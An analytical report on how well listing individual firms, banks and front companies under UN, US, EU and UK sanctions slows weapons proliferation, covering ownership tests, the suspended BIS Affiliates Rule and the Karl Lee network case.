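# How well sanctions on individual firms, banks and front companies work against weapons proliferation, and what that implies for AI labs and cloud providers

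## What a listing does and how its effect is judged

Weapons proliferation is the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and of the missiles and drones that can carry them. A country that wants such weapons but cannot make every part at home has to buy abroad, usually through companies. A trading house places the order, a bank sends the money and a shipping agent moves the goods. Since the mid-2000s, governments have tried to slow weapons programmes by formally naming individual companies and restricting what others may do with them. This naming is called a listing, or designation. It differs from an embargo on a whole country, though governments often use both at once. The US Commerce Department now also uses one kind of listing against AI developers and server makers, so the record of listings against missile and nuclear suppliers is relevant to how well they could work in the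 AI industry.

The case for targeting buyers as well as goods is that weapons programmes buy many ordinary industrial items, which a customs officer has no reason to stop unless he knows who ordered them. *The Financing of Nuclear and Other Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation* (Brewer, 2018) drew on data from the UN panel that monitored sanctions on Iran, on which Brewer had served as the financial expert. Perhaps 10 percent of the shipments to Iran's nuclear and missile programmes contained goods on the control lists that supplier countries agree among themselves. The rest were largely standard industrial items. The figure is rough and covers only shipments that came to the panel's notice.

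### The instruments and what each forbids

When the UN Security Council places a person or organisation on a sanctions list, member states must freeze its assets and prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from making funds available to it. Each state does this through its own law, and many do it badly. The U.S. Treasury Department's *2026 National Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against illicit finance, found effective controls on proliferation finance in fewer than 20 percent of jurisdictions in its fourth round of reviews, and that nearly half lacked an adequate legal framework. UN lists also exist only where the Council can agree. Brewer notes that the UN framework rests mainly on sanctions against North Korea and Iran (the return of the Iran listings in September 2025 is disputed),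 and that the Council never agreed on sanctions over the Indian and Pakistani nuclear programmes or Syria's chemical weapons.

The main US instrument against proliferators is *Executive Order 13382* (2005), which imposes blocking sanctions, or asset freezes. Nobody may pay out, transfer, export or withdraw any property of a listed party that is in the United States or held by a "United States person". US persons also may not supply a listed party with funds, goods or services, or accept any from it, even if these have nothing to do with weapons.

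President George W. Bush named eight organisations in the order's annex. Three were North Korean, four Iranian, and one was a Syrian research centre. Officials can add others on three grounds:

- The State Department can name a foreign person that has materially contributed to proliferation, attempted to, or poses a risk of doing so.
- The Treasury can name anyone who has given financial, material, technological or other support to such activity or to a listed party.
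- The Treasury can also name anyone whom a listed party owns or controls, or who acts on its behalf.

The targets get no warning because, according to the order, they could move their money instantly and make the freeze ineffective. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes the names on its list of Specially Designated Nationals, the SDN List. A separate ownership test extends the freeze to some companies that OFAC has not named.

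"United States person" covers citizens, permanent residents, anyone on US soil, and companies organised under US law together with their foreign branches, but not a German bank in Frankfurt. Secondary sanctions extend US pressure to such foreign firms and banks by threatening to penalise them for dealing with a listed party, even where the deal has no other tie to the United States. For a bank, the main threat is usually the loss of its accounts at US banks. Not every proliferation listing carries this threat. Under the Treasury regulation that implements the order, in the January 2025 text that FindLaw reproduces, OFAC adds the words "Secondary sanctions risk" to the entries of parties it has blocked over North Korea. Companies that US financial institutions own or control abroad face a direct ban on certain dealings with those parties.

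Under Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the US counter-terrorism law of 2001, the Treasury can find that a foreign financial institution is of "primary money laundering concern" and, as the most severe measure, forbid US banks to keep accounts for it. Unlike a freeze, this leaves the institution its money but cuts off its access to the dollar system. In October 2025 the Treasury took this step against Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate that, according to the Treasury, had helped North Korea launder at least $37 million in digital assets from cyber thefts.

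The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Entity List under a different body of law, the Export Administration Regulations, which govern US-origin goods, software and technology and certain foreign-made ones. Under BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements*, anyone who wants to send a listed party an item covered by its entry must first obtain a licence. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2025) explain that each entry sets its own scope and its own policy for judging applications. BIS describes the policy as "most commonly, a presumption of denial", which means that officials refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. The licensing exemptions available for other buyers almost never apply. The requirement holds whether the listed party is the purchaser, the forwarding agent, the consignee or the final user. BIS had long said this in its notices, and it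 added the point to the regulation in a rule in the Federal Register (2020).

A party can be added to the Entity List for reasons other than weapons proliferation. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury must have "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the party is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The committee cannot list a US person. Because the list is an export control, it does not freeze the target's money. An American company may still buy from a listed firm or pay it, provided that no controlled item moves without a licence and no other sanction applies.

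The foreign direct product rule makes US export controls harder to escape by extending them to certain goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. On the Entity List, the rule applies only to entries with particular footnotes. A manufacturer outside the United States may need a US licence to sell a firm with such a footnote a product that has never been in the country. One footnote concerns chipmaking equipment, and its requirements vary by the seller's home country and the location of its parent company.

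The two systems can overlap. An SDN listing under certain executive orders also brings an export licence requirement, and BIS warns that OFAC authorisation does not always remove the need for BIS authorisation.

### One purchase, followed from order to payment

An invented example shows where these measures apply in a transaction. A missile programme wants 200 pressure gauges that a manufacturer in Ohio sells mainly to breweries. Ordinary customers need no licence for them. The programme's purchasing office is on the UN list, the SDN List and the Entity List, so it sends money to a front company, a trading company that an associate registered last year in an Asian port to hide the real buyer. The front company tells a distributor in a neighbouring country that the gauges are for a bottling plant. The distributor orders them from Ohio, a freight forwarder ships them, and the front company's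 bank pays the distributor in dollars.

That last step involves a bank that none of the companies chose. A foreign bank without a branch in the United States keeps a dollar account at a bank that has one. In this arrangement, called correspondent banking, the foreign bank is the "respondent". When two Asian firms settle a bill in dollars, balances usually change on the books of a bank in New York. According to 2019 and 2020 data in the U.S. Treasury Department's *National Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment* (2022), the dollar accounted for more than 40 percent of the world total in each of several measures, including trade invoicing, cross-border loans and foreign exchange trading. A sale between two foreigners therefore often falls under U.S. jurisdiction, even if the goods are not American.

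| Link in the chain | What can stop the purchase there | Who has to notice, and what |
|---|---|---|
| State programme | All three lists, if it orders in its own name | Any supplier or bank that checks the name |
| Front company | A new listing, or a BIS notice to its suppliers | Intelligence and enforcement officials, who must connect it to the programme |
| Distributor | The Entity List licence requirement, which follows US goods abroad; the UN freeze under local law | Sales staff, who must doubt the bottling plant |
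| Manufacturer | The licence requirement; US blocking sanctions | Export compliance staff, who know the distributor and the stated user |
| Shipper | The licence requirement; detention by customs | The forwarder or a customs officer, who must compare papers, cargo and destination |
| Front company's bank | The UN freeze under local law; fear of secondary sanctions | Staff who opened the account and can ask who owns the firm |
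| US correspondent bank | Blocking sanctions on the payment; a Section 311 ban on the foreign bank's account | Screening staff, who have the names in the payment message and little else |

Executive Order 13382 already covers most of this scheme, although nobody outside the scheme has seen a listed name. The ban extends to any interest a listed party has in a transaction, and evasion is itself a violation. But the people in the middle of the chain do not know that a listed party is involved. The correspondent bank in New York has the name of a year-old trading company that is on no list. It is the least able to find out more because, as the U.S. Treasury Department acknowledges, correspondent banks do not generally check their respondents' customers.

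Criminal cases in the same assessment show how people exploit these gaps. In January 2024 US prosecutors charged four Chinese nationals with using front companies in China, from as early as 2007 until at least 2020, to buy American electronics for organisations tied to Iran's military. According to the charges, the sellers believed the goods would stay in China. Another indictment alleges that the founder of a US payments company moved about $530 million through the American financial system in under two years, told his banks that he had no business with Russia, and whited out the names of Russian customers on invoices. In both cases, the accused allegedly lied to the sellers or banks that were supposed to check.

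Shipping offers another chance to stop the goods, but people miss that one too. In late 2024, a Panama-flagged carrier took on sensitive machinery bound for Iran. Its Singapore-based charterer knew it had to check that the shippers and consignees were not on sanctions lists. Others in the chain disguised the destination or failed to check. By contrast, US customs officers detained a shipment of 200 military-grade radios that a buyer meant to send to Russia through Latvia. The buyer later pleaded guilty.

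BIS has two tools for dealing with front companies. It can tell an exporter privately, at first orally, that a named customer may be acting for a listed party and that sales to it now need a licence. Its rules for the list also allow it to list an address without naming a firm, either when several listed firms share the address or when officials do not know the name of the firm there. Both tools depend on an official having already found the customer or the address.

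### Private screening and over-compliance

Banks, exporters and shipping lines do most of the day-to-day work of applying a listing. Their staff check the names of customers and counterparties against the official lists, usually with software, and hold any transaction that produces a match. This screening is cheap and quick, and banks on several continents can close a listed party's accounts within days of OFAC publishing its name.

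List screening can catch only the names officials have put on the list. Brewer found in 2018 that most financial institutions rely on it and that governments generally require nothing more of them. He saw very little evidence that any banks, apart from possibly a few large international ones, had built warning signs of proliferation finance into their checks. This is partly because trade finance involves millions of transactions a day, almost none of them connected with weapons, and a payment for a pressure gauge looks the same whether or not the gauge is meant for a weapons program. The U.S. Treasury Department's *National Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment* (2018) describes financial institutions as generally unwitting participants in proliferation deals.

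Screening misses unlisted fronts, and it also stops a good deal of lawful business. A bank that processes one forbidden payment risks a large penalty, while a small trading customer may earn it only a few hundred dollars a year. When a customer's links are unclear, closing the account costs less than investigating it. Refusing permitted business for this reason is called over-compliance, and official guidance encourages it to some degree. BIS's *What is the Entity List?* confirms that US companies may deal with a listed firm but advises them that transactions "of any nature" with one carry a red flag, so a cautious lawyer will advise against the deal.

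Over-compliance extends a listing's effect to companies and countries outside its legal scope. The best-known early example is Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau that the Treasury named under Section 311 for facilitating illicit North Korean activity. By late 2006, some two dozen financial institutions around the world had reportedly cut or reduced their ties with North Korea, according to the Washington Institute's *The Smart Way to Target Rogue Regimes* (2007). It also reports that a number of European institutions had gone well beyond their legal obligations in response to US financial measures. Its author, Michael Jacobson, had been a senior adviser in the Treasury office for terrorism and financial intelligence and was defending that office's approach in a newspaper. His account is good evidence that banks outside US jurisdiction reacted, but a weak basis for estimating how much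 trade they refused or how much of that trade involved weapons.

This caution by banks gives each listing much more force against a weapons programme at little public cost, but it harms traders who lose their accounts because of their nationality or a business partner. It may also move the problem to careless banks, which take the doubtful customers that careful banks turn away. Procurement networks already favour countries with weaker controls.

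### Three aims and three levels of effect

Whether a listing works depends on what it was for. Sanctions researchers commonly distinguish three aims. Coercion is meant to make a government change its policy. Constraint is meant to make a capability slower, more expensive or harder to acquire, whatever the government wants. Signalling is meant to express disapproval, both to the target and to anyone thinking of imitating it.

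The same measure can score differently on each. After the US finding against Banco Delta Asia, the authorities in Macau froze nearly €19 million in accounts at the bank, and North Korea refused to return to the six-party talks on its nuclear programme until it got the money back. Jacobson counts this as leverage, though the measure arguably held up the negotiations it was supposed to help. The evidence of constraint is stronger, since North Korea lost banking relationships well beyond Macau. The measure also plainly worked as a signal, at least to banks.

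Most of the argument over listing individual companies is about constraint, and here there are three levels at which to look for an effect:

- **The listed firm.** Did it lose suppliers, customers or bank accounts?
- **Its network.** Could the brokers, front companies and banks around it still buy and pay, perhaps under new names?
- **The weapons programme.** Did it get fewer parts, worse parts or later parts, and did that show in what it built?

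Results can differ between the individual target, its network and the weapons programme, as the case of North Korea's overseas bankers shows. UN resolutions require host countries to expel these bankers, and between 2016 and 2024 the number of countries known to host them fell from 14 to four. The U.S. Treasury Department attributes the fall to enforcement by the hosts and to North Korean withdrawals. By late 2025 only China and Russia remained. This was a real loss for the representatives who had to leave and for their banks, but the network kept operating. From 2023 to mid-2024 the bankers still working in those two countries handled transactions worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The weapons programme also continued, and in October 2024 North Korea carried out its eleventh intercontinental missile test since announcing a military expansion plan in 2021.

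A smaller episode shows the same pattern in more detail. Two UN-listed North Korean banks, Foreign Trade Bank and Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation, obtained correspondent accounts at a bank in South Ossetia, a Russian-occupied region of Georgia. A Russian bank served as go-between, in a scheme that the US Treasury says Russia's central bank orchestrated. To fund the accounts, North Korean representatives arranged deliveries of millions of dollars and roubles in banknotes. Banks don't move money that way by choice, so isolation from normal banking had probably made business harder for the two banks, although they could still pay for Russian fuel.

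Judging the effect of an Entity List listing also requires knowing when a firm's fronts began buying for it. BIS listed the Advanced Engineering Research Organization, a Pakistani company, in 2014. Ten years later it added nine more Pakistani entities for acting as the company's fronts and purchasing agents. The US account does not give the dates when the nine began this work. The original listing appears to have closed the company's direct route and led it to find others. But if some of the nine were already buying for it before 2014, the network was hidden from the start, and their role is not evidence of how quickly a listed firm can replace its suppliers.

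Even the US government is cautious about claiming that sanctions have held back a whole weapons programme. The Treasury's 2018 assessment calls it "generally impossible" to separate the consequence of one procurement from a country's broader weapons effort, and the 2022 edition repeats the point. Engineers may have had a spare, used a cruder part, or waited six months for reasons unrelated to sanctions. Brewer judges that sanctions on North Korea appear to have failed because economic strain neither delayed nor deterred its weapons programme. He may be right, but the programme might have advanced faster without sanctions, and test launches alone cannot show whether it would have. Because a defender of sanctions can say this of any failure, the more useful evidence comes from closer to the listed firm, where researchers can compare its trade, accounts and suppliers before and after the listing.

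## When a restriction on a parent reaches its subsidiaries

A researcher comparing a listed firm before and after its listing first has to know which companies the listing covers. Large industrial groups trade through dozens of separately registered companies. In the summer of 2025, the Chinese telecoms maker Huawei had 131 majority-owned subsidiaries outside the Entity List restrictions, according to company data published by The Wire China, a news site on Chinese business. If a listing covers only the company it names, all of these subsidiaries can keep placing orders. If it also covers whatever that company owns or runs, each supplier has to find out who owns its customers, which is much harder than looking up a name.

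### Ownership tests and control tests

Under the 50 percent rule in OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property and Interests in Property Are Blocked* (2014), any company in which blocked parties together hold 50 percent or more is also blocked, whether or not it is on the SDN List. OFAC set out an earlier version in 2008, but until August 2014 it informally told companies that it did not add up the stakes of different blocked parties, according to the law firm White & Case. The rule therefore did not apply to a company in which two blocked parties each held 49 percent.

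OFAC also counts shares held through another company, but only if blocked parties own at least 50 percent of that company. In OFAC's example, a blocked person owns 50 percent of Entity A, which owns 50 percent of Entity B. Entity B is blocked, although the person's economic share in it is only 25 percent. With five such links, the person's share of the last company would be about 3 percent, and the rule would still apply. If the person instead owned 49 percent of a holding company that owned all of Entity B, the rule would not apply to Entity B.

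In most OFAC programmes, controlling a company without owning at least half of it does not trigger the 50 percent rule. A blocked party could hold 10 percent of the shares and choose every director without the company being blocked automatically. OFAC advises caution with such companies and warns that it may list them later. Executive Order 13382 lets the Treasury list companies that proliferators control, but officials have to find and name each one.

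In the EU and the United Kingdom, a restriction can reach a company that a listed party either owns or controls. EU Council guidance defines ownership as a stake of 50 percent or more, a threshold that was "more than 50 percent" until a 2024 revision, and lists signs of control such as the power to appoint most of the board. Ownership or control creates a presumption that money paid to the company benefits the listed party, which the facts of the case can rebut. EU courts accepted that full ownership by Bank Melli, a listed parent, was sufficient ground for freezing the assets of its London subsidiary. British sanctions regulations have set the ownership threshold at more than 50 percent of shares or voting rights. They also cover a company if the listed party can appoint most of its directors or could reasonably be expected to get its way in the company's affairs. British guidance adds together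 the holdings of separate listed parties only if they act jointly or one controls the other's rights.

UN resolutions use broad terms and give little guidance on what they mean. Security Council Resolution 2094 of 2013, on North Korea, extends the asset freeze to entities that listed parties own or control, but it doesn't set an ownership percentage or define control. Each country settles these details in its own law, so two countries can treat the same subsidiary differently.

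BIS long took the narrowest view. Its guidance called subsidiaries, parents and sister companies "legally distinct" from a listed entity, and the licence requirement applied to them only if BIS listed them too. The requirement did cover branches, because a branch is part of the same legal person as its head office, but generally only in the country named in the entry. A listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia was not covered unless BIS also listed the office or there was information that the goods were meant for the Chinese company.

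Subsidiaries were never allowed to buy on a listed parent's behalf. Kharon, a company that sells ownership data, quotes BIS guidance that a supplier would probably be in violation if it sold to a firm acting as "an agent, a front, or a shell company" for a listed entity. The rules left a gap when a subsidiary said it wanted the goods for itself and its supplier had no reason to think otherwise.

Under each of these approaches, a restriction reaches a company's subsidiaries more readily than its parent. A BIS listing of a subsidiary does not cover the parent unless the entry says so, and OFAC's ownership test counts only what blocked parties own. If officials list only an operating company, its parent therefore remains free to set up a replacement, whereas listing the parent would cover both companies under an ownership test.

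### One ownership chart under each test

Suppose that two firms, A and B, appear by name on every list. They have interests in four other companies, none of them listed and none of them American:

- **Jointco:** A owns 30 percent, B owns 20 percent, and unconnected investors own the rest.
- **Boardco:** A owns 49 percent, and a shareholder agreement lets it appoint most of the directors.
- **Plantco:** A owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 60 percent of Plantco.
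- **Tailco:** Jointco owns 60 percent.

The table shows whether the restriction on A and B extends to each company.

| Company | OFAC's 50 percent rule; BIS's Affiliates Rule when in force | EU | UK | UN wording | BIS before the Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointco | Yes: 30 + 20 = 50 | Yes, by presumption | No, unless A and B act together or one of them has control | Each state decides | No |
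| Boardco | No, though officials advise caution | Yes, through control | Yes, through control | Yes, through control | No |
| Plantco | Yes, although A's economic share is 36 percent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tailco | Yes, because Jointco counts | Yes, by presumption | Same answer as for Jointco | Each state decides | No |

Plantco is the only company treated the same way under every test except the old BIS one. A New York bank must freeze Jointco's money but can legally pay Boardco. A London bank must freeze Boardco's money but may find that it can pay Jointco. A bank with offices in both cities will probably refuse to pay either company.

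It also matters which lists A and B are on. If A were only on the Entity List and B only on the SDN List, OFAC would count only B's 20 percent and Jointco would not be blocked. The Affiliates Rule adds stakes across the two lists, but it counts an SDN's stake towards the 50 percent only if the SDN is listed under certain programmes, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) explains. OFAC's rule brings an asset freeze, while the BIS rule brings only a licence requirement.

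### The Affiliates Rule

BIS adopted the ownership test for its own lists in an interim rule in September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed entities, whether directly, through other companies or combined, became subject to the same licence requirements as its owners. The rule applied to owners on the Entity List, on BIS's list of military end-users, and on the SDN List under certain programmes, including those on weapons of mass destruction. It also made every listing apply worldwide, which brought in the Malaysian sales office.

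A jointly owned company is subject to the strictest of the restrictions on its owners. BIS gives an example in which Company A holds 35 percent of Company C and Company B holds 15 percent. Company A needs a licence for every item subject to US export rules, and its applications face a presumption of denial. Company B needs licences for a narrower range of goods, and its applications are judged case by case. Company C is subject to A's terms. Those terms would still apply if the stakes were reversed and A held only 15 percent, so a minority shareholder can determine what a company may buy.

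The same principle applies to licence exceptions and foreign-made goods. If only one owner qualifies for an exception, the jointly owned company cannot use it. If one owner's entry carries a footnote that triggers the foreign direct product rule, that rule also applies to the jointly owned company, even though the company is not on any US list.

BIS expected exporters to have trouble finding out who owns their customers, so it added Red Flag 29 to its guidance. Suppose an exporter learns that A has a stake in Jointco but cannot find out how large the stake is. The exporter has a duty to establish the percentage. If it cannot, it must either apply for a licence under the rules that apply to the listed owner or find an applicable exception. The application must name the listed owners, describe the exporter's research and explain why that research did not establish the percentage. If BIS finds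 that the stakes are below 50 percent, it returns the application with a note that no licence is needed.

An exporter that has never heard of A has no such duty under the red flag. But liability is strict, so shipping to a covered company is a violation even if the exporter did not know who owned it. Knowledge affects only the penalty. If a listed firm holds a significant minority stake (below 50 percent) in a company or shares board members with it, BIS treats that as a sign that goods may be diverted to the listed firm.

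The BIS rule does not cover US companies, even if a listed foreign firm owns all their shares. The American subsidiary of a firm on the Entity List can therefore buy controlled equipment for its own use in the United States, although it would need a licence to send it to the parent. OFAC's guidance makes no such exception and refers to "any entity". BIS also left out the subsidiaries of companies that merely operate at a listed address. Its listing committee can exempt individual affiliates that pose no significant risk of diversion, and an affiliate can request an exemption itself.

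### Six weeks in force, then a trade truce

The rule took effect on September 29, 2025. BIS also issued a temporary licence, valid for about two months, for trade with covered affiliates in certain allied countries and with some joint ventures involving US or allied firms. On October 30, Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed on a trade truce. According to the law firm Blank Rome, the United States would suspend the rule for a year, and China would suspend its October 9 restrictions on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets. Another firm, Squire Patton Boggs, reports that China would also issue general licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite.

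The suspension began on November 10, 2025. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year as Part of the US-China Trade Deal*, by Egan, Fisch and colleagues, points out that BIS suspended the whole rule, including for affiliates of listed firms outside China. So a deal over Chinese minerals also restored the old BIS treatment for subsidiaries of listed Russian and Pakistani companies. OFAC's 50 percent rule still applied to any of those subsidiaries whose owners were blocked.

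Under BIS's suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025), all of the rule's changes would return to the regulations on November 10, 2026 unless BIS acted first. In late September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension of the truce, and on November 9 BIS published a matching extension of the suspension to January 10, 2027, according to the National Law Review. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason and did not consider the public comments it had received on the original rule. The latest available account, Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), dated November 23, gives the same end date.

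Specialists differ on what exporters must do during the suspension. Crowell & Moring advise that the duty under Red Flag 29 continues. That may be sensible as a precaution, but it looks mistaken as a statement of law, because the stay covers the part of the regulations to which BIS added that red flag. The older duty not to supply a listed firm through a front still applies.

For weapons control, uncertainty is probably the more serious problem. A listed group that expects the rule to return can use the suspension to stock up or rearrange its shareholdings. The National Law Review predicts that Washington will keep using the rule as a negotiating tool, so enforcement would depend on mineral supplies and tariffs as well as the risk of diversion.

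### How many companies an ownership test adds

Published estimates of how many companies the rule would cover run from thousands to tens of thousands. WireScreen (2025), which sells data on Chinese companies, identified more than 20,000 in China, against roughly 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List itself, or about 15 unlisted companies for each listed one. Kharon, another data seller, had earlier found that an ownership test would cover thousands of new subsidiaries, few of which appeared on any government screening list. A third, Sayari (2025), gives tens of thousands, apparently worldwide. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2025) more cautiously estimates "thousands—potentially tens of thousands".

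These sources agree on the rough scale, but they are less independent than they look. The data companies sell the ownership checks that the rule would require, and the law firm advises on them. The Huawei count comes from WireScreen. The US-China Business Council (2025), which represents American companies in China, also cites a figure of more than 20,000, which may well come from WireScreen.

BIS estimated that the rule would bring 245 more licence applications a year and 35 more appeals. These figures are far lower than the totals above, but many of the 20,000 companies may never buy anything that US export rules cover. Exporters may also stop selling to doubtful customers rather than apply for a licence, especially where officials refuse licences by default. Judging the rule's effect would require knowing how much equipment had been flowing to listed firms through their subsidiaries, which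 neither the totals nor BIS's estimates measure.

### Whether ownership is the right line

The best argument for an ownership test is speed, because a new subsidiary is subject to the restriction on the day its parent registers it. Under the old standard, a listed firm could register a new company and buy through it until officials noticed, gathered evidence and published another rule. BIS said in 2025 that it had often had to publish such rules. It listed several subsidiaries of the Chinese server maker Inspur two years after listing the parent.

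In September 2025 BIS listed Shanghai Suochen Information Technology, a publicly traded maker of engineering software, and one of its direct subsidiaries, for developing software for customers in China's military industry. Kharon then found several companies one step further down the group that BIS had not listed, and that had dealt with military customers for years, including the People's Liberation Army. Kharon has an interest in the rule, but its example shows that a listing limited to named companies can miss others in the same group that do military business. The ownership test would have automatically covered the companies Kharon found, except for any based in the United States.

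Exporters object that they cannot find the ownership information the rule requires. BIS concedes that checking ownership takes longer than screening names, especially when a listed firm is privately held and little information is public. Under the rule, the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several official lists, would no longer show every company that exporters need a licence to supply. BIS replies that exporters should already be tracing ownership to comply with OFAC's rule. That is a fair answer for a bank or a multinational, but probably less fair for a small manufacturer that has so far relied on checking names.

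The US-China Business Council claims that exporters paused lawful shipments, that Chinese customers designed American parts out of their products, and that foreign competitors without the same duties took the business. The paused shipments are plausible, because exporters who are strictly liable but can't easily see who owns a customer have reason to hold back even lawful sales. But the council wrote within days of the end of the restriction's six-week trial, and for much of that trial a temporary licence allowed some of the affected trade. Its claim of a "durable" loss of market share was therefore a forecast, made by an interested party.

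A listed group can also avoid a fixed percentage threshold by selling a small stake. If B sells one percentage point of Jointco to a friendly investor, the listed stakes fall from 50 percent to 49, and neither US ownership test applies any longer to Jointco or to Tailco below it. A and B may run the company as before. BIS kept the power to list such a company by name and invited comments on whether the threshold should be lower. With a threshold of 25 percent, the group would have to give up more of its profits and votes to avoid the restriction, but the rule would also cover many companies that the listed firm does not direct.

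A control test covers Boardco, and a parent can't escape it just by selling a single percentage point, but control is harder to prove than ownership. A share register may show who owns 49 percent of a company, but it seldom shows who instructs the directors or what a private agreement says about them. One bank may find control where another does not, and both may turn the customer away to be safe. A workable compromise is to apply the restriction automatically at a fixed ownership level and let officials name companies below it where they have evidence of control. The US system works roughly this way when the Affiliates Rule is in force, but it misses companies like Boardco unless officials identify them.

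Neither test is much use against a front company with no visible tie to the buyer. In the earlier example of the pressure gauges, an associate of the missile programme had registered the trading company in his own name. If the programme secretly owns the shares, an ownership test covers the company in law, but the supplier sees only the associate's name. If he owns them himself and works for a fee, the ownership test does not apply. An ownership rule is therefore likely to bind large commercial groups, which list their subsidiaries in their accounts because they need to borrow, report profits and sell shares, so it is more relevant to server makers and cloud companies than to the small brokers who buy parts for missile programmes.

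## Case histories of listed trading firms and front companies

Because ownership tests seldom catch small brokers and front companies, officials have mostly listed them by name. For a few of these firms, court papers, Treasury notices and UN investigations show what happened in the years after they were listed. The longest record concerns Li Fangwei, a trader in the Chinese port of Dalian whom US officials know as Karl Lee.

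### Li Fangwei and sixteen years of new company names

US officials first noticed Li in the late 1990s and early 2000s (Arnold and Salisbury, *Can the U.S. Use Its Long Arm to Stop a Technology Hemorrhage?*, 2023). He began as a middleman, selling through his company LIMMT Economic and Trade to the organisation that runs Iran's solid-fuel missile programme. His goods included gyroscopes, accelerometers and special metals, as well as graphite, some grades of which are used in rocket nozzles. Project Alpha, a research group at King's College London, found that by 2014 he was moving beyond the middleman's role (described in The Diplomat, 2014).

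The Treasury put LIMMT on the SDN List on June 13, 2006, and the listing hurt the company at first. *Treasury Designates Iranian Proliferation Network and Identifies New Aliases*, a Treasury notice of April 2009, reports that many of LIMMT's attempts to collect payment failed. It quotes a letter in which LIMMT asked a customer to pay a new company name, "otherwise, the money can be blocked as of last time!!!" In another, LIMMT told a customer to assure the US authorities that the new company had nothing to do with LIMMT. These letters are better evidence of disruption than the Treasury's claim, because LIMMT wrote them to get paid. They also show that LIMMT tried to get around the listing by collecting payment under a new name.

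On April 7, 2009, the Treasury listed Li himself and added eight of his front companies as aliases of LIMMT. The Manhattan district attorney charged him the same day. According to King's College London (2013), six large US banks had processed payments for Li and LIMMT, whose invoices looked professional and carried five letterheads besides LIMMT's own. Officials took almost 34 months after listing LIMMT to name the fronts, though Li may have needed only weeks to set up the first one.

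Li did much the same again after the Treasury exposed one front, telling companies with LIMMT contracts to pay two others, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Targets Networks for Facilitating Iran's Ballistic Missile Procurement*. Another two fronts sent at least 23 shipments to Iran. In one deal, a front signed the contract for a production line for aramid, a strong synthetic fibre, and Li sent the down payment from an account previously associated with a different front. The Treasury listed eight more of his companies in April 2014, five years after the previous batch. The U.S. Justice Department said many of Li's fronts used LIMMT's address or a close variant, so a bank that compared addresses as well as names could have caught some of them.

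The 2014 listing came with much heavier measures. Prosecutors announced new charges, the State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to Li's arrest, and the U.S. Commerce Department (2014) put eight Chinese companies and one person tied to him on the Entity List. The government also seized about $6.9 million. Li's money was in Chinese banks, where an American court could not reach it, but those banks kept correspondent accounts in the United States. US law allows the government to take an equivalent sum from such an account if it has probable cause to believe that the foreign bank holds forfeitable funds.

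Prosecutors had counted more than 165 dollar transactions by Li's fronts since 2006, totaling about $8.5 million. The seizure therefore equaled roughly four-fifths of his known dollar turnover over eight years, and probably exceeded his profit on it. The count leaves out any business he may have done in other currencies.

China's foreign ministry rejected the charges, RFE/RL reported, and Li stayed in China. His graphite manufacturer, Sinotech Dalian, was among the companies listed in April 2014, but in September it was still advertising on the trading site Alibaba as a verified "Gold Supplier". Alibaba removed Sinotech in November, after researchers at Project Alpha had pointed it out. Their report, *The great takedown* (2014), also found Sinotech on at least fifteen other Chinese trading sites and recorded only a few removals by the end of that month.

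The network was under some strain by then. *Karl Lee, where is he now?* (Liu 2018) used Chinese court records, company registers and trade data to trace it into what Liu counted as its fourth version, which had new officers and owners but the same core people and physical assets. In 2015 and 2016 its companies filed a series of opportunistic lawsuits against Chinese firms, first to force through sales that had failed, in some cases because local export control officials had intervened, and then to claim lost profits. Liu thinks they may have been trying to recoup their losses from the seizure. In September 2018 local officials ordered Sinotech to stop work, on environmental grounds.

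Li may have gone to prison in 2019, but *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023) notes that the evidence is circumstantial. It comes from a German documentary whose makers spoke to a neighbour and to Li's elder brother, who said he could not reach Li. Arnold and Salisbury accept that Li was jailed and think the likely cause was a secret deal between the Trump administration and Beijing. They credit the US measures with making him "substantially poorer" and disrupting some of his business.

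Karl Lee may have been arrested, but his network seems to have kept operating. In 2023 US prosecutors charged Xiangjiang Qiao, a Sinotech employee, over a scheme to supply isostatic graphite, a dense grade used in rocket nozzles, between 2019 and 2022. Qiao allegedly opened an account in the name of a front company called Lexing. Lexing received two transfers from a New York account, $6,255 in 2020 and $8,840 in 2021, according to *Karl Lee Network Procures Controlled Materials for Iran's Ballistic Missile Program* (Cheng, 2024).

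Cheng concludes that the goods were "undoubtedly" for Iran's missile organisations. The indictment, *United States of America v. Xiangjiang Qiao* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2023), is less definite and refers to "a purported Iranian entity". If the charges are true, a company that had been on the SDN List for five years was still willing to sell missile-grade graphite to a customer it believed was Iranian. The charges are weaker evidence that any graphite reached a missile. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Qiao was in China and had not been arrested when prosecutors announced the charges.

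Sinotech also shows that a factory can remain in place after its owner is listed. The company has an 80,000-square-metre plant outside Dalian, which is much harder to replace than a company name, yet it kept its name throughout. The documentary's crew walked in through an open gate in August 2021 and found rusted machinery and nobody there. Krzyzaniak still judges the plant active, based on company records showing at least eight employees, a truck visible in a satellite image, and a statement by Li's younger brother, who owns 76 percent of the firm. None of this evidence shows how much the plant was producing.

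### Dandong Hongxiang, a Chinese trader for a listed bank

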